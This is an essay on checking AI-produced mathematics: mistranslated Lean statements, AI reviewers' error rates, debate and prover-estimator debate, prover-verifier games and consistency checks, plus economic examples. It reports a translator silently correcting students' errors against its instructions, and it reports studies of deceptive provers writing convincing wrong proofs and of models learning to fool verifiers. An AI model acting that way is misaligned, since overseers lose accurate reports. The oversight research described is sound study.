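The paper's argument uses an imagined textbook passage. The passage takes a polynomial equation from an infinite list and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers for the other unknowns. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an *n* exists. If it doesn't, a faithful translator has to refuse to translate the passage. The paper proves that no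 algorithm can decide whether *n* exists for every equation on the list, even with the help of a machine that solves the halting problem. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so the set of *n* for which it has no solution is empty. A careless translation still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

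The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every text in an infinite family, but it does not show how often translators make mistakes in the texts that mathematicians write. It also assumes that the translator must always deliver either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "I cannot tell", or one that writes "suppose such an *n* exists" into the formal statement and leaves the author to prove it. Human translators have no general method for these equations either.

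Mathematicians already face a similar limit. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, yet Lean can check any particular proof it receives. Similarly, people can read a particular formal statement and decide whether it is faithful. Once they have, the impossibility result does not weaken the proof. The default value in the example is a more practical concern, because such values are common in Lean and an ordinary-looking definition can hide them.

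### Ways to test a statement

One way to test a formal statement is to prove easy consequences that everyone already accepts, much as programmers test code on inputs where they know the answer. If an author defines "prime number" so that it includes 1, an attempt to prove that 1 is not prime will fail and expose the mistake. The Formal Conjectures repository contains 2,144 such test statements and 608 basic facts about its definitions. Together they make up 36 per cent of its contents, and nearly all of them have proofs.

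Testing small and extreme cases is also a good way to expose default values. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) describe how their AI agent mistranslated a textbook exercise about a group of invertible matrices into the claim that any nonempty set of *n* × *n* matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix refutes this. The zero matrix has no inverse in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib assigns it the inverse 0, so the set meets both conditions without containing the identity. Another mistranslation, by Claude Opus 5.5, implied that there is only one commutative group of each size. This is true for sizes 1, 2 and 3, but there are two commutative groups of size 4.

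A more systematic approach is to ask an AI prover to refute the statement. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on both the statements and their negations, and most of what it solves is misstated. A surprisingly easy proof is also a sign that the statement may be misstated. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 formal statements, each checked by two AI reviewers. One compares the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other looks for a loophole that allows an easy proof or refutation.

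Such loopholes have affected claims about open problems. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that this version was weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different fault, an unintended extra assumption, but notes that Aristotle's proof did not use it. In Problem 480, the formal statement required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

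A prover's failure can also be a sign that the statement is false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI system that was trying to prove them. The system kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and proposing ever more drastic reorganisations of it. Eventually a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people check every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, and check it again if a `sorry` persists.

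### Removing a clause

Another test is to delete a condition and see what goes wrong. Most textbooks leave the word "nonempty" out of the maximum theorem, but the formal version is false without it, because a function on the empty set has no maximum.

Artificial Wasteland applies this test to the theorems in Alpöge's release and proves in Lean what each deletion does. Without the clause that excludes the negative even numbers, for example, *s* = −2 would be a counterexample to the formal Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland also proves that deleting the condition *s* ≠ 1 leaves an equivalent statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* traces the zeta function's default value at 1 to the convention, several steps earlier in the construction, that 1/0 = 0. Nobody chose the value directly, so it was unclear at first whether it was zero.

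For the Dirichlet L-functions, the inequalities are the clauses to test. The theorem covers zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1, and it would be false if it also covered real part 0. The release also has a version restricted to primitive L-functions, whose repeating pattern of coefficients does not come from a shorter pattern, and this version needs the strict inequality too. For example, the repeating pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0 gives a primitive L-function whose value at 0 is −(1 − 2 − 3 + 4)/5 = 0. The strict inequality excludes this zero at *s* = 0, which has the wrong real part.

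Another of the theorems states that these functions have no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" would make the statement false, because the zeta function is one of these functions and has zeros with real part exactly 1/2.

In all these cases, the condition excludes something mathematicians already know must be excluded, which is good evidence that the statement is right. But removing clauses can only test the conditions that are present, so someone has to look for a counterexample to find a missing one.

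### Comparing and translating back

Two people can also formalise the same theorem separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. An error would then go unnoticed only if it appeared in both versions or in a definition they share. The equivalence proof is informative only if it derives each version from the other without proving either one from scratch, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. For example, once Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof in Lean, it can also be proved equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4.

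Zhang and colleagues used a test with this safeguard on 183 pairs of translations that AI judges had accepted. It proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the two translations were written differently. The other 70 are unresolved, because failing to find a proof of equivalence does not show that two statements differ. Even for a famous conjecture, it is possible that nobody has tried to prove two formal versions equivalent. In 2020 Gomes and Kontorovich formalised the Riemann hypothesis using a different function from the one in Mathlib's version. The mathematicians who wrote Mathlib's version said in 2025 that they had not tried to prove the two equivalent.

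Readers who do not know Lean may want an AI system to translate the formal statement back into words. This can reveal a swapped quantifier or a missing assumption, but can also hide the problem. A back-translation of the faulty matrix statement would probably read "closed under products and inverses", which sounds like the original. Bastounis and colleagues add that someone has to check the back-translation too.

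Translators also tend to correct mistakes without saying so, which can hide the errors a reader most needs to find. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (about 2 per cent), compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19 per cent). In 12 cases a student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system fixed it because the step would not compile as written, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

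### How often are formal statements wrong?

The most detailed measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, produced translations that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7 per cent.

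Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and found 54 of them unfaithful by majority vote. An expert also checked a sample of 70 accepted translations and found 3 wrong. If that rate holds for all the accepted translations, about 60 of the 198 that compiled, or 30 per cent, were wrong.

With access to Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced more translations that the judges accepted, but also more that compiled and were rejected. Without any tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. In runs with error messages, the judges accepted 83 per cent of the results that took one or two steps, but only 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24.

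Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94 and 96 per cent of the statements. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these translations, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of them. The true error rate could be higher, because the review missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it against human judgments, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

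A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 1 per cent are bad, 8 per cent of its rejections are correct, so people who check the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms.

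People also make mistakes when formalising research mathematics, which is harder to state than textbook exercises. Browning and colleagues spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed each statement in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations. In 7 others, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as printed. One gave an upper bound containing the logarithm of a quantity that could equal 1. The logarithm would then be 0, but the number it was supposed to bound is always positive. Nearly all the missing assumptions were trivial ones that an expert would have filled in without thinking.

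An audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, which people wrote, sometimes with AI tools, found 14 that did not match the intended claim. Only 3 were weaker than intended, which could have made them too easy to prove. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, and 4 were impossible to prove as stated.

| Study | Who wrote the formal statements | What was checked | Share found wrong |
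| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent using GPT-5.2 | 198 textbook translations that compiled | About 30%, partly estimated from a sample |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Translations that GPT-5.2 rejected | 0.5% of all that compiled |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Translations that GPT-5.2 rejected | 1.4% of all that compiled |
| *LeanSide* | AI system | 1,155 steps in students' proofs | 2% of correct steps, 19% of incorrect steps |
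| *Formal Conjectures* | People, some with AI tools | 100 statements | At least 14% |
| Browning and colleagues | People | 50 research theorems | 22% before correction |

Totals for the whole repository are harder to interpret. *Formal Conjectures* gives 291 corrected misstatements, while Browning and colleagues count 511 corrections by 2 October 2026. The two papers also give different counts of the statements themselves, 7,559 and 3,604, so neither paper's figures give a reliable error rate.

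Large projects with little human review can go much further wrong. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in that book, but McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

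Browning and colleagues corrected their 50 statements before publishing them, and nobody had found another mistake by the time they wrote their paper. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of them in Lean. A false statement cannot have a valid proof, so these 40 do not have the kind of error found in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proved statement could still be weaker than the theorem in the journal, and ruling that out depends on the people and AI systems that compared the two.

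## Can AI reviewers judge work that people cannot?

More than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, and a formal proof can cover only part of what matters about an economic model or an engineering design. An AI reviewer is an AI system asked to find errors in a result or judge whether it is right. It can read all of these manuscripts, models and designs, and it is fast and cheap. But its verdict is an opinion, and it can miss a real error or object to a sound step.

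### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly of competition problems. The best AI judge they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for a human judge.

Research papers are much harder to review than competition proofs, which are short. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son and colleagues tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of the errors. Only 6 per cent of its complaints matched a known error, though this figure is probably too low, because a complaint about a real error that nobody had reported would count as a false alarm. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same error again.

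*To Err Is Human* (2025) avoids this problem by having human experts check the reviewer's complaints. Bianchi and colleagues ran a reviewer based on GPT-5 on papers from leading AI conferences and journals. The experts checked 316 of its complaints and confirmed 263 (83 per cent), though most of the mistakes were minor. This rate doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer missed.

These models are at least a year old, and newer ones do better. The newer models caught errors that Browning and colleagues had overlooked in their own formal statements, but they still missed some errors in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

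Longer proofs give an AI reviewer more chances to be wrong. If it objects to one correct step in 1,000, it will raise three false alarms on average in a flawless proof of 3,000 steps, with only a 5 per cent chance of raising none. An author can answer three precise objections fairly quickly, so that rate is tolerable. Missed errors are worse because nobody knows to look for them.

Several of the top five economics journals are trying an AI reviewing tool called Refine. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports a claim by Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, that the tool finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already reviewed. Golub has an interest in the tool's success, and a "problem" could be anything from a notation error to a false theorem.

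### Masullo's draft

On 20 November 2026, hours after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo that aims to prove a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for about 12 years, and that his former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading it closely for months. Vakil and Conrad had wanted to give him another year to revise it and have experts check it, but Vakil posted it early because of Alpöge's announcement.

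About eight hours later Vakil added an update, which Torres quotes. Several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

Anyone could have found some of the gaps without knowing the mathematics. According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a heading on page 514 has nothing beneath it except the footnote "Include section." The chapter that should derive the hypothesis is two pages long, and its first theorem reads only "Let *F* be a number field". The draft also has 17 undefined references, printed as "??". Masullo said it was in no condition to submit or circulate, and that he knew it contained many errors.

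Other problems took more understanding to find. 财联社 cites a summary by the mathematician John Baez of reports from AI-assisted readers that a key calculation may be wrong and that an inference elsewhere fails. APPSO describes a LessWrong user who read the draft quickly with AI tools and thought that the first six chapters were largely complete and that the formula for treating primes one at a time could be a real contribution. But the step from there to all primes together was missing, and that step is almost equivalent to the hypothesis.

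The AI-assisted readers worked quickly, though Conrad may already have known about much of what they found. Their reports were useful because each identified a passage where a mathematician could check the complaint without trusting the model. A complete 940-page proof would have been a much harder test, and even if AI reviewers had found nothing wrong with it, that would not have established the theorem.

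### Four flawed economics papers

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested AI models on four published papers, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. For three of the papers, Toda named a proposition and asked whether its proof was correct. For the fourth, by Miao and Wang, the question was whether their model produces asset bubbles in the standard sense. These were the first answers:

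| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tirole (1985) | Endorsed it | Endorsed it | Endorsed it, but noted other gaps |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Endorsed it | Endorsed it, but noted a weak step | Found the flaw |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Endorsed it | Found the flaw | Found the flaw |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Endorsed it | Endorsed it | Found the flaw |

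Kocherlakota's proof wrongly assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√*t*), for *t* = 1, 2, 3, …, is a counterexample. It swings between −1 and 1 forever, but √*t* grows ever more slowly, so the jumps shrink towards zero. ChatGPT Pro gave a similar counterexample and then proved the proposition differently. Toda, who co-wrote the published correction, found the model's proof more elegant.

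An error in a paper by Tirole with over 2,000 citations went uncorrected for more than 40 years. Tirole argued that once an economy's rents become negligible, the interest rate must approach the level it would have without them. But his argument does not rule out the interest rate rising without limit while capital shrinks to zero. ChatGPT Pro called the core logic correct until Toda asked why this step followed. It then identified the gap and, after several more prompts, gave a counterexample with a complete proof.

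Toda writes in the abstract that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance". This is too harsh on ChatGPT Pro, which found two of the flaws after Toda had named only the proposition. But naming the proposition narrowed the search, and the model may have seen the corrections to those two papers in training, because they had been public since 2023 and 2020. The Tirole test was cleaner because Toda switched off web search and memory, and the published correction was only weeks old, although a working paper had been online since July 2025. In that test the model missed the error at first.

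All four papers were flawed, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Several models conceded an error after Toda pressed them, but a model that gives in to every objection would have done the same. A fairer test would also challenge correct steps and count how often the models wrongly back down.

Toda thinks that a competent person working with a frontier model would probably outperform a typical referee. That may be a low standard, since none of the ten referees and advisers who assessed Stachurski and Toda's paper seemed to have read the proofs. The comparison covers only a paper's internal logic.

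### Measuring a reviewer without reference answers

Toda could score the models because the errors were already known. For a new result, an editor can instead plant errors and see how many the reviewer catches. Suppose an editor plants 40 errors in a long proof, and the reviewer catches 30 (75 per cent) and also finds 12 real errors. If it catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the proof had about 16 real errors, of which 4 remain. This estimate is rough, because the reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent, which would leave between 2 and 8 real errors undetected.

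Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, which the author has already missed. A sign changed at random, for example, often contradicts the next line. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov and colleagues made subtler changes. They altered competition problems so that the statements were false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model in the test, accepted the false statement 29 per cent of the time.

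An editor can also compare two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one found. If it catches half of all errors, its 15 are half of the total, so the total is 30. The general formula is

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

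Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

The formula assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. If the proof contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 50. The estimate can also be too high if, for example, one reviewer concentrates on algebra and the other on definitions, because their lists will overlap less.

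Someone also has to remove the false alarms before using the formula. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 complaints were mistaken, and none of those appeared on the second list, the estimate would fall from 30 to 22.5.

Logic Matters' *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* describes a case with little overlap. Three AI models had already checked the files of a category theory textbook. A newer version of Claude then found more errors, and Gemini, working from the same files, found others, with "markedly less than 50% overlap". Suppose, for illustration, that each had found 20 errors and 8 were the same. The formula would then estimate 50 errors in total, with 18 still to find. A small overlap is generally a reason to keep looking.

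### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The overlap method works best when reviewers have different weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

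*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, and that an AI judge tends to give higher scores to models that resemble it. A reviewer from the same family as the system that wrote a proof may therefore be too lenient and less likely to notice the mistakes they share.

These studies used multiple-choice questions and general tests, so their figures may not apply to reviewing long proofs. Still, as with proof checkers, agreement between similar reviewers is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. An editor would usually gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as a numerical test or a human specialist, than another AI model.

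### Debate

A reviewer that works alone has to find an error and also convince someone that it is real. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. For a long proof, a debate could go like this:

1. The defender claims that the proof is right and lists its main intermediate results.
2. The challenger picks one part of the argument that it says is wrong.
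3. The defender breaks that part into smaller pieces, and the challenger picks again.
4. When a single short step remains, the judge decides whether it is sound.

If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. In a debate about Kocherlakota's proof, the last step could be the claim that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of some fixed size. The challenger would offer sin(√*t*) as a counterexample, which a judge who knew no economics could check with a calculator.

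In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge working in polynomial time can use debate to settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. With advice from only one AI system, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where positive answers have short certificates. However, perfect play may require an impractical amount of computing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras show that for computations that can be written out step by step, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work.

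The early experiments mostly tested a different advantage, which was access to information the judges lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AI models debated questions about a story that they could quote but the judges could not read. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without a debate.

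A person checking a proof has the whole text but cannot follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes similar tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than listening to a single AI adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. But when the judge already had all the information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

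In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI system, by up to about 10 percentage points. Debate is less reliable when the overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimate that an overseer 400 Elo points weaker succeeds 52 per cent of the time in their debate game. In chess, a gap of that size would give the stronger player about ten times the weaker player's expected score. The debate result was the best among their four games, but it is far too low for certifying a theorem.

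### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that a dishonest debater can build a false argument from so many plausible steps that neither debater knows which one is wrong.

Suppose a defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts that each one contains no factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, and the smaller one lies in one of the ranges, but neither debater knows which. A challenger who picks a range at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false assertion. Here the challenger could use a quick test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, but many disputes have no such shortcut.

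Changing the rules in the challenger's favour doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who rejects every long argument in which the challenger can't find a flaw will also reject true ones. But accepting all such arguments lets dishonest ones win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

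In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9999 per cent chance of containing no factor. Together, these estimates allow for about one false assertion, enough to cast serious doubt on the main claim. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably show that any single estimate is wrong. The estimator can therefore resist the false argument without finding its flaw. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the honest side needs only about as much computing as its opponent.

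One condition of the method is that a true claim must have a stable argument, whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A long deduction can fail this test. If a proof needs a million steps and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole proof has a 37 per cent chance of being right. Such a deduction is a better candidate for a proof assistant, which can remove the small doubts about each step. The method is better suited to a conclusion with several independent lines of support, such as a cooling design backed by simulations, hand calculations and experience with similar devices.

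### Training for checkable solutions

Developers can also train AI systems to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. A strong model learned to write correct solutions in a helpful role and convincing wrong ones in a deceptive role. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time judged the solutions written in the helpful role more accurately.

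Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they assessed them. But training for solutions that are easy to check lost some of the gain in accuracy. The decoupled games proposed in 2026, which separate solving from explaining, are meant to avoid this loss.

The school problems had reference answers, so the researchers knew which solutions were wrong. Research problems need a verifier that can judge the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one on proofs graded by experts. A verifier could learn to give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaw, so the developers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The proof-writing model learned from the verifier's scores and learned to assess its own work. With a large amount of computing, the system scored 118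 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

AI verifiers are easier to check on competition problems, because experts can still grade the proofs and see whether the verifier accepted a wrong one. When nobody can grade the proofs, a proof-writing model may learn to write flawed proofs that its verifier accepts. Planting errors in proofs can reveal some of the flaws the verifier misses, but only the kinds that someone thought to plant.

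### Consistency checks

A reviewer may also notice that a system's answers contradict each other, even if nobody knows which answer is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr propose this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine stronger than any human could give opposite assessments of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible. In a test on legal decisions, an AI system granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history.

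An editor can catch some of an AI reviewer's mistakes without understanding the proofs, by checking whether its verdicts are consistent. The reviewer should give the same verdict on a proof after someone renames its variables, and it should never accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. If it fails either test, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that employment will fall next year and a 50 per cent chance that it will not. A trader could sell the forecaster a ticket for each outcome, at 70 cents and 50 cents. The trader will have to pay out a dollar on exactly one ticket, and so is certain to make 20 cents. The researchers found that more consistent forecasters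 tended to be more accurate, so a consistency score is useful before the outcomes are known.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A reviewer that always overlooks the same kind of error will give the same verdict however someone rewords the proof. A forecaster that gives a 90 per cent chance that employment will fall and a 10 per cent chance that it won't passes the trader's test, even if employment is almost certain to rise.

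## What does a proof show about an economic model?

An economic model consists of assumptions about people and markets and the conclusions that follow from them. The minimum-wage model might assume that many small firms compete for workers, and that each firm keeps hiring as long as an extra worker brings in more money than the worker costs. It follows that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Another model might assume a single large employer that holds wages down by hiring fewer people, in which case a moderate minimum wage can increase employment. Both derivations are valid, so a proof assistant would accept both, but the ministry still has to find out which assumptions fit its labour market.

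### The second-price auction

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. He proved that bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid.

Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder, who is considering bids of $80, $100 and $120. The bidder's profit is $100 minus the price after a win, and zero after a loss. It depends on the highest bid that anyone else makes:

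| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding $80 | Profit from bidding $100 | Profit from bidding $120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The middle column is never the worse choice. To prove this for every case, let *v* be the bidder's value, *b* the bid and *r* the highest rival bid:

- If *b* is above *v*, it changes the result only when *r* lies between them. The bidder then wins and pays *r*, which is more than the painting is worth, and loses *r* − *v*.
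- If *b* is below *v*, it again matters only when *r* lies between them. The bidder then loses the auction and misses a profit of *v* − *r*.

Ties do not help a dishonest bidder either. If *r* equals *v*, every bid gives a profit of zero. If *r* equals a false bid *b*, the bidder earns no more than an honest bidder would.

The proof does not depend on the number of rivals, their values, or whether they bid sensibly. Few results in economics need so little.

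### What people bid in the laboratory

Kagel, Harstad and Levin ran this auction with volunteers in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (1987). They told each bidder what the item was worth to him or her, and paid the winner the difference between that value and the price. Prices averaged about 11 per cent more than truthful bidding would have produced. Kagel and Levin found in *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993) that about two-thirds of bids in five-bidder auctions were above the bidder's value, and only about a quarter equalled it.

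People with experience of real auctions still make mistakes, but different ones. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012), in *Behavior in Second-Price Auctions by Highly Experienced eBay Buyers and Sellers*, found that only about a fifth of bids equalled the bidder's value, and that these bidders bid too little about as often as too much.

People are slow to learn partly because bidding above their value rarely loses them money. Someone who values the item at $100 but bids $110 loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between those amounts. Otherwise the result is the same as if they had bid $100.

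The theorem only identifies the best bid, so these experiments do not refute it. To predict what people will bid, we must also assume that they find the best bid and use it. The theorem itself assumes that bidders care only about profit. Someone who gets $10 worth of pleasure from winning effectively values the painting at $110, and should bid $110.

Kagel, Harstad and Levin also ran an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder who values the item at $100 should drop out at $100, and one who also gets $10 worth of pleasure from winning should stay until $110. Prices soon settled close to the prediction without that pleasure, so pleasure in winning is probably not the main reason for the high sealed bids.

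Shengwu Li offers an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the point where the bidder could first depart from it, its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. When the ascending price reaches $100, dropping out gives zero and staying in can give at most zero, so dropping out is obviously right. In the sealed-bid auction, an honest bid of $100 might win nothing, while a bid of $120 might win the painting for $5. To see that the honest bid is still the better strategy, a bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as the table does. Li's experiment also found more truthful play in the ascending version.

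Li's theorems are no more valid than Vickrey's, but their assumptions about how people reason fit the experiments better.

### Aumann's theorem

Formal proof can still find mistakes in the derivation, as in a reported case that attracted attention in June 2026. The Fortune article *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes EconLib, a planned public library of economic theory in Lean. Axiom, the company that announced the formal classification of finite simple groups, is building it with the Harvard economist Scott Kominers. EconLib's first public result concerned a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. Axiom's system had flagged a gap in his proof.

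The theorem is about two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. Suppose their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then the two probabilities must be equal.

For example, take four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Whatever they learn, both give a probability of 50 per cent to the event that the state is 1 or 4.

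The general proof is short:

1. Let *C* be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and that both people can always tell apart from the rest. In the example, *C* is all four states.
2. Ann's probability is common knowledge, so it is the same number for every piece of information she could have received within *C*.
3. The average of identical numbers is that number, so Ann's probability equals the probability of the event given *C*.
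4. The same is true of Bob. They started with the same probabilities, so the two numbers are equal.

The last step fails if Ann and Bob start with different probabilities. Suppose Bob gives the four states 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent. Whatever he learns, his probability for the event is 80 per cent while Ann's is 50, so each can know the other's probability and still disagree.

According to Lichtenberg, the gap was an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. The article does not identify the assumption, so it is unclear what was missing. A theorem can include assumptions that nobody proves. For example, Aumann's paper assumes that no combination of the two people's information has zero probability, which ensures that every average in the proof is defined. A proof has a gap only if it relies on a claim that needs its own argument and does not have one.

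Aumann's theorem still stands. Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Kominers and a group from Axiom have formalised its proof in Lean. Axiom Math's repository for this work, *Agree to Disagree*, contains the original output of the company's AI prover and a final version that people tidied by hand. The headline's "broken proof" is therefore misleading, and so is the article's claim that nobody had proved the theorem before. Kominers's colleagues took the news calmly because they assumed that Aumann knew about the point.

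In a comment on Aaronson's post, Michael Frank Martin suggests that the formal version only needs Ann and Bob to give the event the same probability given *C*, which is a weaker assumption than a shared starting point. But step 3 shows that these are the probabilities they end up with, so the weaker assumption restates the theorem's conclusion. Aaronson, a computer scientist, asked what new thing anyone had learned from the formalisation, since economists have understood for half a century that people with different starting probabilities can agree to disagree.

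Kominers hopes EconLib will make the models behind merger guidelines more precise, because lawyers and economists sometimes argue about those models' foundations. But a court cannot check a proof to decide which firms compete in the same market. Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean in antitrust work, told Lichtenberg that the big disputes are about questions like that one, though he said such a library would be useful.

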